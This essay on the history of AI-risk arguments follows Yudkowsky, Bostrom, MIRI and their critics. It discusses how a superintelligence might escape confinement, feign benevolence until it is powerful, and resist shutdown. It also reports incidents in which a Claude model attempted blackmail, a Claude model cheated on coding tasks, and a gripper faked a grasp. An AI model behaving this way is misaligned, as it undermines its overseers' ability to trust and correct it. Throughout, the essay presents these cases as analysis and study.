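In the 2026 paper, Bostrom calls the risk from superintelligence substantial and tries out values from 1 to 99 per cent without choosing one, so the paper does not show that he now thinks superintelligence is less dangerous. He had already recommended an early arrival in 2002 and 2003, mainly as protection against nanotechnology, whereas in 2026 he relied mainly on the deaths that superintelligence could prevent. The second reason also dates from 2002, when he wrote that, if the people now alive are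 what matters, a delay of eighty years would itself be a major existential risk, since nearly all of them would die in that time. The change of reasons would be more suspicious if he had found the second only after the first weakened.

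## Others in the same circle: who became alarmed and who did not

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both began by hoping for superintelligence and later warned about it, but two cases are too few to show whether such hope tends to lead to fear. Other people read the same books, argued on the same mailing lists and made similar forecasts about machines. Some of them became alarmed, most did not, and one expected machines to displace humanity and didn't mind. Comparing them is useful because anything they all had in common can't explain why only some became alarmed.

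### Vinge and Joy

Vinge, whose book had given Yudkowsky his purpose in life, published his main essay on the Singularity in 1993. In it he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the period afterwards could be "pretty bad" and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He suspected there were worse ones, such as a world in which minds of roughly human ability were kept for menial work.

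Vinge also thought that none of the obvious safeguards would work. If one country banned the research, another would gain the advantage. Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines, either physically or with built-in rules. In response to physical confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. As for built-in rules, he argued that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

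Accepting all this put Vinge close to the strong claim, but he didn't make it. Unlike those who became alarmed, he doubted that anyone could forecast what such minds would do. He saw the Singularity as the point where our models fail, so he had no basis for calling catastrophe probable. He guessed that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced human, because humans evolved to compete to the death. In a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he repeated that his idea did not specify what the post-human world would be like. He also ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software.

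Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, became alarmed through contact with enthusiasts. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he dated his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with machines and becoming nearly immortal. Joy felt sure Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". He then read a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, which made him more uneasy. He flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

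Joy disagreed with Kurzweil and Hillis about human competence. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he thought people overestimate their ability to design things. His main fear was self-replication, whether in engineered germs, nanotechnology or robots, rather than a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

Joy's account fits the charge of conclusion-first reasoning better than Yudkowsky's does, because Joy felt sure of the danger before he had done most of his reading about it. But he had grown up on Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek*, and they had not frightened him while he thought intelligent machines were far away. He read Drexler's book on nanotechnology in the 1980s and felt calm afterward. When he reread it in 1999 or 2000, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. His forecast had changed. Kurzweil had persuaded him that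 intelligent robots were a near-term possibility, and a physicist then told him that molecular electronics had become practical, which led him to expect computers a million times more powerful by 2030.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec's forecast was grimmer than most of the pessimists' forecasts. Joy quotes a passage in which Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America. After the Isthmus of Panama joined the two continents, slightly more efficient mammals from the north eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time, but Joy understood him to mean that robots would eventually succeed us.

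This did not trouble Moravec, who thought of the machines as humanity's "mind children" and was content for them to inherit the future. He expected probably the same outcome as those who were alarmed, but he did not think it was bad. Yudkowsky had consoled himself with a similar thought in 1998.

Kurzweil was hopeful about humanity's survival, though less so than his reputation suggests. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" the new technologies, which allows for a risk of nearly 50%. In his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. He objected to Joy's remedy of giving up whole fields of research because he thought it would drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He preferred narrow bans, such as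 one on building devices that can replicate themselves in the wild.

Kurzweil argued that defences can keep up with threats, and cited computer viruses as evidence. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but defences had improved along with the viruses, and he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. The comparison is fair for engineered germs but poor for superintelligence, which could outthink whoever maintained the defences. Kurzweil said almost nothing about that case.

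### Hanson on sudden takeoff

Hanson doubted the intelligence explosion itself. In "Staring Into The Singularity", Yudkowsky had imagined that computers as capable as human researchers would take two years to double computer speeds. Running twice as fast, they would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total would be 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which computing power would be infinite.

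In September 1998 Hanson objected that this makes the doubling time shrink in proportion to the thinking devoted to the problem, and that nothing like that had happened before. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. He didn't expect the doubling time to halve if the number of hardware researchers doubled the next year. If computers did come to dominate the economy while improving at their usual rate, he thought the economy might double every two years, which would be extraordinary but would leave people time to react.

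Yudkowsky answered that the calculation was only an illustration of positive feedback. He wrote that he believed the Singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he could build a greater-than-human intelligence within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, and he expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

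Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this at length in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed. Yudkowsky held that a single project could pass some threshold and outgrow the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Hanson agreed that machine minds, probably simulations of human brains, would transform the economy as thoroughly as farming and industry had, but he denied that the growth would be confined to one project. He argued that progress mostly consists of many small improvements, which thousands of firms make and copy from one another. A project that cut itself off would therefore fall behind, and one that traded with the others would spread its gains.

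If Hanson was right, no single machine could impose its goals on everyone, and a badly designed one would face rivals as capable as itself. He could therefore accept that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives and still not expect the disaster that Yudkowsky did. But even if he was right, that would rule out only a catastrophe caused by one dominant machine. In Moravec's account, robots displace people through ordinary competition, without a sudden takeoff.

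### Goertzel and Hibbard

Ben Goertzel had worked more closely with the Singularity Institute than anyone else in this group. He was an AI researcher who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. In 2008 the institute helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, and he took the title of Director of Research. He was still an adviser when he rejected the institute's central argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. This is a version of the strong claim, and because of it, people influenced by the institute had been telling him they hoped his project would fail.

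Goertzel accepted the weak claim. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the strong one, so he assembled it himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into something hostile.
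3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", or sudden intelligence explosion, is fairly likely.
4. A hard takeoff from any design that isn't provably friendly will probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first point reasonably plausible and disagreed with the institute mainly about the others. Human values had changed throughout history, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after AI had advanced fairly gradually to the level of a highly intelligent human. On the fourth point, he thought nobody could estimate the odds before experimenting with early systems. He wanted to build things like artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics, and then decide whether to go further.

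Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument gives critics some support, because six years after Yudkowsky made the strong claim, a well-informed associate still could not find the full case for it in one place. But Goertzel compiled his premises from things that people at the institute had often said and written, so the parts of the argument existed even if nobody had put them together to his satisfaction. He also had a reason to resist the Scary Idea, since accepting it would have meant giving up his kind of work.

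Bill Hibbard, who also expected superintelligent machines, disagreed about the second premise for a different reason. In 2001 he proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making them value that happiness. Yudkowsky objected with his example of the tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied in *Two draft papers* (2006) that the machine would not be fooled at all. He argued that nobody gives the machine its code to check against what the programmers meant, and that the result would look stupid only to people who wanted something else. He admitted that he had made the same mistake for some years.

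### Ideology and religion as explanations

The people who disagreed about catastrophe still had much in common. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began a long debate about the institute's views by listing beliefs they shared. They agreed, for example, that involuntary death is bad, that technology can prevent it, and that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines. Several writers think this shared outlook explains what its holders believe about AI.

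Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the religious comparison at length in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In popular writing on robotics, he found much the same pattern that Thelot describes, plus a promise of perfected bodies. His main examples included Moravec and Kurzweil, so the pattern fits people who looked forward to the event at least as well as people who dreaded it.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known ideological explanation. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future). In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute,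 DAIR, introduces the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, so the theory is primarily about why people want to build AGI.

Torres extends the religious explanation to fear. In a 2023 Truthdig article for a general audience, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres described transhumanism as a secular religion that atheists invented to replace the hope they had lost, with AGI in the place of God. Torres wrote that as AGI came closer, some believers began to worry that it would destroy them instead. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres restated this as two alternatives: superintelligence brings utopia, or people lose control of it and it may destroy them.

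In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) adopt Gebru and Torres's account of the history and add a survey of 69,290 conference papers. They found that 11 per cent of AI safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of AI ethics papers. The survey is good evidence about what safety researchers study now, but it can't show how anyone came to believe in the danger in the 1990s.

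Shared background explains the importance claim well. Hanson complained in September 1998 that lots of people in these discussions saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. We would expect this if the conclusion had spread through a subculture whose members were supplying their own reasons. Yudkowsky made much the same observation that month in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession and Yudkowsky, "because he loved intelligence", exalts intelligence above all other things. The parody includes sceptics who dismiss the Singularity as "another apocalypse meme", so the circle knew the religious explanation long before Geraci, Gebru or Torres published theirs.

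Background does much worse at explaining who expected catastrophe. Moravec, Kurzweil, Hanson and Goertzel shared most of Yudkowsky's assumptions about technology. Within this group, people who became alarmed and people who did not were about equally likely to have that background, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it was no use for predicting who would become alarmed. Thelot likewise describes optimists and doomers as sharing the same story about the Singularity with different endings. Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, imagines a Silicon Valley party whose guests argue over whether to delay superintelligence and whether humans need to survive it, and calls these differences small variations on one vision. The differences may be small for explaining why companies are racing to build superintelligence, but they are what an explanation of the fear of it has to account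 for.

The dates are also a problem for Torres's account. Torres traces Rationalism to LessWrong in 2009 and longtermism to the early 2010s, but Yudkowsky was making the strong claim by 2004. Vinge wrote about extinction in 1993 and Bostrom in 1997, so people did not need AGI to be close before they worried about it. Torres does place the hope before the fear, which matches the records on Yudkowsky.

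In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan gives the shared outlook a more modest role, comparing it to liberal democracy. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and equal laws, but that agreement wouldn't tell the peasant which party anyone supports. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, such as whether AI might drive people extinct within 30 years. Most of the splits inside the circle were also factual. Kurzweil disagreed about defences, Hanson about local growth and Goertzel about gradual progress. Moravec, the exception, disagreed about what was worth preserving.

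### The people nobody counted

Defenders of the ideological explanation could still argue that a transhumanist background made people more receptive, so that transhumanists were more likely than other people to come to expect catastrophe. This is plausible, but testing it requires knowing what share of each group did, and histories of famous advocates don't include that.

Suppose 100 people on the Extropians list held the importance claim in 1998. If 90 of them later adopted the strong claim, either their background or the arguments had a very powerful effect on people like them. If only five did, most people with the same starting point ended up with other views, and something else must explain the five. Yet the biographies of "early AI-risk advocates" could look the same in both cases, because the term covers only people who became alarmed. This selection problem affects defenders as much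 as critics. A critic may find a longing for paradise in every advocate's past, and a defender may find a reluctant convert, but neither has shown how often such people came to the opposite view.

Goertzel came closest to estimating how often people who knew the argument accepted it. He wrote that most of the other knowledgeable futurists who had engaged closely with the institute's view rejected it, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. He didn't say how many people he had in mind, and Bostrom is a doubtful example, since four years later he called catastrophe a plausible default outcome. But if Goertzel was even roughly right, most people who knew the argument well did not become alarmed, which makes it harder to argue that a futurist background led naturally to alarm. Whether their rejection also counts against the arguments is a separate question.

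The comparison group in this section has the same weakness, since its members all published something that people remember. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had singled him out for criticism because Hibbard had put his idea in a peer-reviewed journal. Most of the others whose views he wanted to rebut had expressed them in conversation or on email lists. People who read Vinge with interest and then moved on probably left even less of a record, while those who became alarmed had an institute and later a forum where they could keep writing. Nobody appears to have done a fair count, which would start with everyone who endorsed the importance claim on the Extropians list by a fixed date and follow what each of them said about catastrophe over the next ten years.

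## Yudkowsky and his institute after 2003: from serious risk to near-certain doom

Yudkowsky made the strong claim in 2004, in an essay and on a mailing list for people who already took the Singularity seriously. For years afterwards, he and his institute made more guarded claims in their papers for outsiders. In 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Guarded papers and franker talk, 2006 to 2013

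Yudkowsky (2006) gave no probability of disaster in a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He noted that nobody could look up this risk in statistics, unlike the risk of asteroid strikes. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI wasn't deadly in itself, if people knew they didn't know. The danger was that researchers would pile up working algorithms without understanding the result and wrongly believe that it would be friendly. He thought a sudden jump in intelligence was likely, but if none came, people could probably switch to trying to make most AIs friendly.

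Critics could quote one sentence of the draft against him, in which he says he has "given my own conclusions and done my best to support them". He was explaining that he cited so little earlier work because he had found almost none. A few pages later he called it a serious error to start from a conclusion and look for reasoning that leads to it.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that the institute did not see its job as predicting whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly. They thought a broad range of AI designs could cause human extinction, but they didn't estimate how likely anyone was to build one. They had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, and they expected the risks to become easier to reduce as it got closer. They also thought a treaty restricting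 AI would be hard to enforce.

These papers firmly support the weak claim but not the strong one. But the institute was writing for possible donors and collaborators, so it had a reason to avoid sounding hopeless. The 2010 paper said there would be no point in trying to intervene if the outcome were already settled.

Yudkowsky was franker in conversation. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting with the institute, by then renamed MIRI. He said he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now that's about to destroy the world" and using some research results to make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning. He didn't expect them to, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

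Two of the visitors disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought developers could add safety later if researchers did more of the technical work in advance. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether putting a neural network for vision into an AI would already make it unsafe. Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" with that if people understood the learning algorithm. He worried about systems that rewrite themselves, and about the change of context when a system becomes superintelligent. A system might pass 10,000 tests in simulation and then fail in the real world, because the real world differs in kind from the tests. He didn't believe statistical testing could establish even a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence would behave well.

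### Near-certainty, 2014 to 2025

The first clear estimate comes from Soares. In 2014, the year before he became MIRI's director, the *Financial Times* reported that he saw only a 5 per cent chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. In 2022 a MIRI colleague recalled that Soares had become more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some important people in AI had impressed him. For a time he gave humanity a double-digit chance. According to the colleague, he lowered it again when politics deteriorated and he decided that those people were less capable than he had thought. Yudkowsky and Soares approved this account before the colleague posted it.

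From 2013 MIRI mainly studied the mathematics of idealised agents. In 2017 it began looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its connections to reduce errors. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive.

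On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", a joking title for a seriously pessimistic post. According to a summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he thought humanity was very likely doomed because alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) is extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan. He urged people to maximise the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). On a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts equally, so raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 33 to 50 per cent. This gives people who expect to fail something to work for.

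That June Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that he would accept an AI that could do something big enough to protect the world from other AIs, if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought present methods fell far short of even that. He attributed most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first try, because a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He also thought developers couldn't safely wait, because within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, he expected five others to be able to as well.

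He also had reasons specific to how people now train AI. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. He inferred that training a system hard for one result doesn't make it want that result. He also expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour would, because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that merely happens to produce good behaviour during training. Researchers couldn't check an AI's goals directly because they didn't understand what went on inside the network. MIRI had also tried and failed to describe an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to make them do so.

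He wrote that none of this made the problem impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Some of his colleagues were less sure. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the risk from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. It explained in its 2024 strategy update that it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time, and that politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This reversed the institute's old position, since Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 against regulating AI. MIRI thought efforts to secure such an agreement were very unlikely to succeed but more promising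 than anything else, and described the situation as "a little less bleak" than a year before. It still considered superintelligence important, and wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strong claim most plainly in their 2025 book, where they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. A member of MIRI said in a discussion of that year's fundraiser that the institute's next projects would again be unlike anything it had tried before.

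### What moved the conclusion

The change was smaller than a comparison of the 2010 paper with the 2025 book suggests. The MIRI colleague described Yudkowsky and Soares as having gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". If Soares was already at 95 per cent in 2014, later events cannot explain most of his pessimism. Moving from 95 per cent to the 99.5 per cent that Samuel attributes to Yudkowsky takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 10. Yudkowsky and Soares probably seemed to harden their views partly because they became more candid.

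Shorter timelines are the easiest to check of the reasons given at the time. In 2010 the institute wasn't confident of human-level AI within decades, and in 2013 Yudkowsky was talking about a project 30 years away. When MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years. Some staff had also come to believe, because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that a world-destroying AI might need few or no new algorithms. If making AI safe takes decades, learning that it may arrive in nine years is a good reason to be more afraid.

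MIRI's failed research is weaker evidence. Of Soares's three explanations for the failure, only the difficulty of the problem implies that other researchers will fail too. If MIRI's theory was flawed, Soares and Yudkowsky should have become less confident in other conclusions that depended on it, possibly including some of their reasons for pessimism. But MIRI wrote that disappointment with its own work had not made it less pessimistic about everyone else's. It seems to have given bad news more weight than doubts about its theory. However, MIRI told its donors plainly that its largest project had failed, in a year when one funder alone had given it $4.38 million. Soares's more hopeful period also suggests that good news could carry weight, though the evidence for that period is a later recollection.

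### Whether the strong claim came from deep learning

In the 2025 argument about nineteenth-century warnings, Barnett thought Yudkowsky began "explicitly and primarily" arguing for the strong claim only around the time deep learning emerged. He took the new book's announcement, which referred to "current techniques", as a sign that deep learning was now the main reason for such high confidence.

Several people replied that the argument was much older. One of them searched Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky had explained his ideas about alignment, and got two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function". Other documents support this. When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted the danger, Yudkowsky gave him a list of premises and asked which he denied. The list, reproduced in Caplan (2016), begins with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Caplan accepted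 that AIs are not "automatically nice". A later defence, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, starts from the power of general intelligence.

Barnett dates the strong claim too late. Yudkowsky had made it by 2004, about eight years before deep learning began to dominate AI research. But Barnett is right about the 2006 and 2010 papers written for outsiders, which contained no such forecast.

It is only partly true that the earlier arguments already implied the strong claim. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence support only the weak claim unless people are also likely to build AI by methods that don't let them choose its goals. Yudkowsky discussed such methods in the 2006 draft, where he wrote that neural networks were opaque and that the most powerful techniques of the day had "basic incompatibilities" with what Friendly AI required. His nightmare was that the field would perfect such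 techniques until together they produced a dangerous AI, and that nobody could then make a friendly one without redoing decades of work.

Deep learning came close to fulfilling that condition. Someone who had said in 2006 that success with opaque methods would be very bad news should have become more pessimistic when those methods succeeded. We would expect this order from a person following an argument, and it is some of the best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour from after 2003. His remarks in 2013 complicate it a little. He told Amodei that he had few worries about statistical learning at its then-current level of power, but added that he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

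### Whether contrary evidence could count

The essay by Barnett and colleagues is the most detailed charge that Yudkowsky and Soares would not let evidence count against their view. Its three authors run an AI company, so they would lose a great deal if governments adopted MIRI's policy. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and that people rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training explains a chatbot's friendly tone. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that it would be silly to believe this without specific evidence.

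The comparison with a colleague who bakes cookies leaves out what Yudkowsky and Soares think makes AI different. We know a lot about why people bake for their colleagues, but a chatbot is friendly because training adjusted it millions of times to produce that behavior. On their view, a friendly conversation with a chatbot is therefore almost no evidence about its motives, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

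Yudkowsky gave this answer before chatbots turned out to be polite. In 2006 he described an AI that works well while it is weaker than its programmers and produces a catastrophe once it is stronger. The 2010 paper warned that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful. In *AGI Ruin*, five months before the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that many of the worst problems would not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. These earlier statements are good evidence that he and Soares did not reinterpret their theory to fit the facts. But they also support much of the other complaint, that the theory makes few predictions anyone can test before it is too late.

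But the two authors do treat some behaviour as evidence. In online material accompanying the book, they list six kinds of incident, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, a Claude model cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots driving users to delusion. They say their theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this kind of behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that such conduct is rare and thoroughly human. One reader thought this reply missed the point, because a selfish human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

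If such incidents support the theory, their absence would have counted against it. Suppose they are 90 per cent likely if the theory is true and 60 per cent likely if it is false. Observing them then makes the theory slightly more probable (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), while observing none would have made it much less probable (a ratio of 0.25). So the theory is not strictly unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares can also reasonably give more weight to misbehaviour than to politeness, since developers try to train misbehaviour out. But Barnett and colleagues fairly demand a statement, made in advance, of how little misbehaviour would have reassured the two.

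One of Yudkowsky's older predictions partly held up. In 2006 he imagined an AI that worked out how proteins fold, ordered some from a laboratory by post, and used them to build nanotechnology within about a week. Critics doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. *AGI Ruin* notes that they had said so less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures very accurately. But AlphaFold 2 shows only that one step of the scenario was feasible, and it solved that step without being generally intelligent or dangerous.

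The two sides also disagree about whether evolution is a good guide to training. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is much closer to how a brain learns, and people do predictably learn values from those around them, so those raised where everyone condemns lending at interest come to condemn it too. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2022 and called it a rationalisation, because evolution is the only process we have seen produce general intelligence, and the humans it produced did not keep its goal. This is a poor answer, because a single case is weak support when there is a specific reason to think the next one will differ, and he didn't explain there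 why the difference wouldn't matter.

He and Soares have a stronger case that people must align a dangerously powerful AI on the first try. Barnett and colleagues say that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing the problems they noticed. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI has a real option of overthrowing people only when it expects to win, so practice on weaker systems may never reveal how it would choose. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 shows that developers can fix problems they notice, but he was worried about hidden ones. Still, a long middle stage would give developers more chances to find hidden problems, for instance by catching an AI that wrongly thinks it can win.

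### Understanding human values and caring about them

People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's early writings predicted that AI would fail to understand what people value. If so, that prediction was wrong, since language models can easily explain why nobody wants a solar system full of tiny smiley faces.

The 2006 chapter supports both readings. In it Yudkowsky retold a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it correctly classified 100 new photographs. When the army tested it, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky suggested that a network trained to recognise human happiness might likewise learn the wrong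 concept and confuse happiness with a smiley face.

Yet on the same page he wrote that a superintelligence would not correct itself just because it knew what its programmers meant, which was much the same answer he gave Hibbard that year. "The code is the AI," he wrote. The 2010 paper proposed that an AI could learn human values by watching people and asking them questions. His prediction was therefore that a superintelligence might understand people and not care, rather than that it would misunderstand them. A chatbot's fluent account of human values doesn't refute that prediction.

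Critics can still make a narrower complaint. In these writings, much of the difficulty lay in giving a machine an accurate picture of human values while it was still weak enough to correct, and the institute described those values in 2010 as extremely complicated and impossible to see at a glance. Language models now have a fairly good picture of them long before becoming superintelligent, which gives developers a target that Yudkowsky seems not to have expected. That makes one of his two obstacles smaller, and in 2022 *AGI Ruin* still maintained that human values were too "weird and complicated" to teach an AI on the first try. This evidence does not affect the other obstacle, which is that nobody knows how to make a network adopt a particular goal or check that it has done so.

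## How the field's arguments changed while its concern remained

Yudkowsky and Soares kept most of their early arguments, but many people who joined the field later did not. In January 2019 Richard Ngo went to a conference on beneficial AI and was struck by how much the participants' reasons for concern differed. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. He thought this variety was weak evidence against their quality. If a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, he wrote, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition".

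He also gave a reason not to give it too much weight, which he credited to fellow researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared that governments would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be far larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. Campaigners in the 1930s might have disagreed about which of these mattered. The fear of a larger chain reaction turned out to be mistaken, but it was still reasonable to worry about nuclear weapons.

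### Why the sudden jump mattered

The oldest argument on Ngo's list, which he attributed to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is that a superintelligence will act as if it were maximising a utility function, that nobody can write down a function that captures what people value, and that the machine will improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct the mistake.

Four months later, Adamczewski explained how much of the case in *Superintelligence* depended on that speed. A single AI can overpower everyone else only if it is far ahead of every other AI, which is unlikely if all of them improve gradually. A sudden jump rules out trial and error, because the first serious failure would come from a machine already powerful enough to make recovery impossible. It also makes it more plausible that an AI would behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending (a "treacherous turn"). If progress is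 gradual, weaker AIs should attempt the same deception first and get caught.

By 2019 several researchers had stopped relying on a sudden jump in AI capability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AIs to improve steadily until they became the main actors in the economy. In Ngo's summary, companies that slow down to make their AIs safer lose out to companies that don't, the AIs' decisions become too complicated for people to check, and control of the future gradually passes to machines that don't share human values. Some researchers worried more about training, because a network can learn a goal that its developers never intended. Others feared that people would misuse AI, or that it would make war between great powers more likely.

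Adamczewski noticed that the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one and often led to a milder conclusion. Misuse and war would rarely threaten humanity's existence, and it wasn't clear whether Christiano would call a gradual loss of influence an existential catastrophe. Ngo's warning applies only if the conclusion stayed the same. Many of these researchers still thought AI deserved urgent attention, but that is compatible with the weak claim and doesn't show that they still held the strong one.

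The change was also less complete than it first appears. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse discontinuous progress with very fast continuous progress. Someone who no longer expects a single machine to make a sudden leap in ability may still expect progress to be too fast for governments to respond.

### Garfinkel's scrutiny

Garfinkel became interested in AI by reading *Superintelligence*, and at first found its case quite convincing. He later went through the older arguments step by step in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

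His first objection was to the "brain in a box" picture, in which AI changes the world very little until one system suddenly matches a human in every ability. If abilities instead spread gradually through many systems, people should see small versions of a problem before large ones. He mentioned a robotic gripper that had learned to look as if it were holding an object when it wasn't. Children also lie long before they are good at it. He found it hard to imagine that, with millions of AI systems in use, nobody would notice a general tendency to deceive until one of them could destroy the world.

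Garfinkel also questioned whether we can infer what people will build from what most possible minds would want. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't choose designs at random. Most possible preferences about the matter in a room would involve tearing the furniture apart, but evolution didn't produce people who want that. The outcome depends on whether the process that creates a technology favours harmless versions of it.

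He compared his position to finding gaps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and the proof may be repairable, but nobody should treat the matter as settled. He was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but many existed only as a few blog posts, and he would not have been comfortable advising large numbers of people to change careers on that basis.

Garfinkel is a useful case because he said how far his opinion had moved. He thought his estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen roughly tenfold. He had become more concerned about other dangers from AI, but not enough to make up the difference. He still thought the field should grow, partly because so few people worked in it. If he had been protecting a conclusion, we would expect him to have found new reasons to be as alarmed as before.

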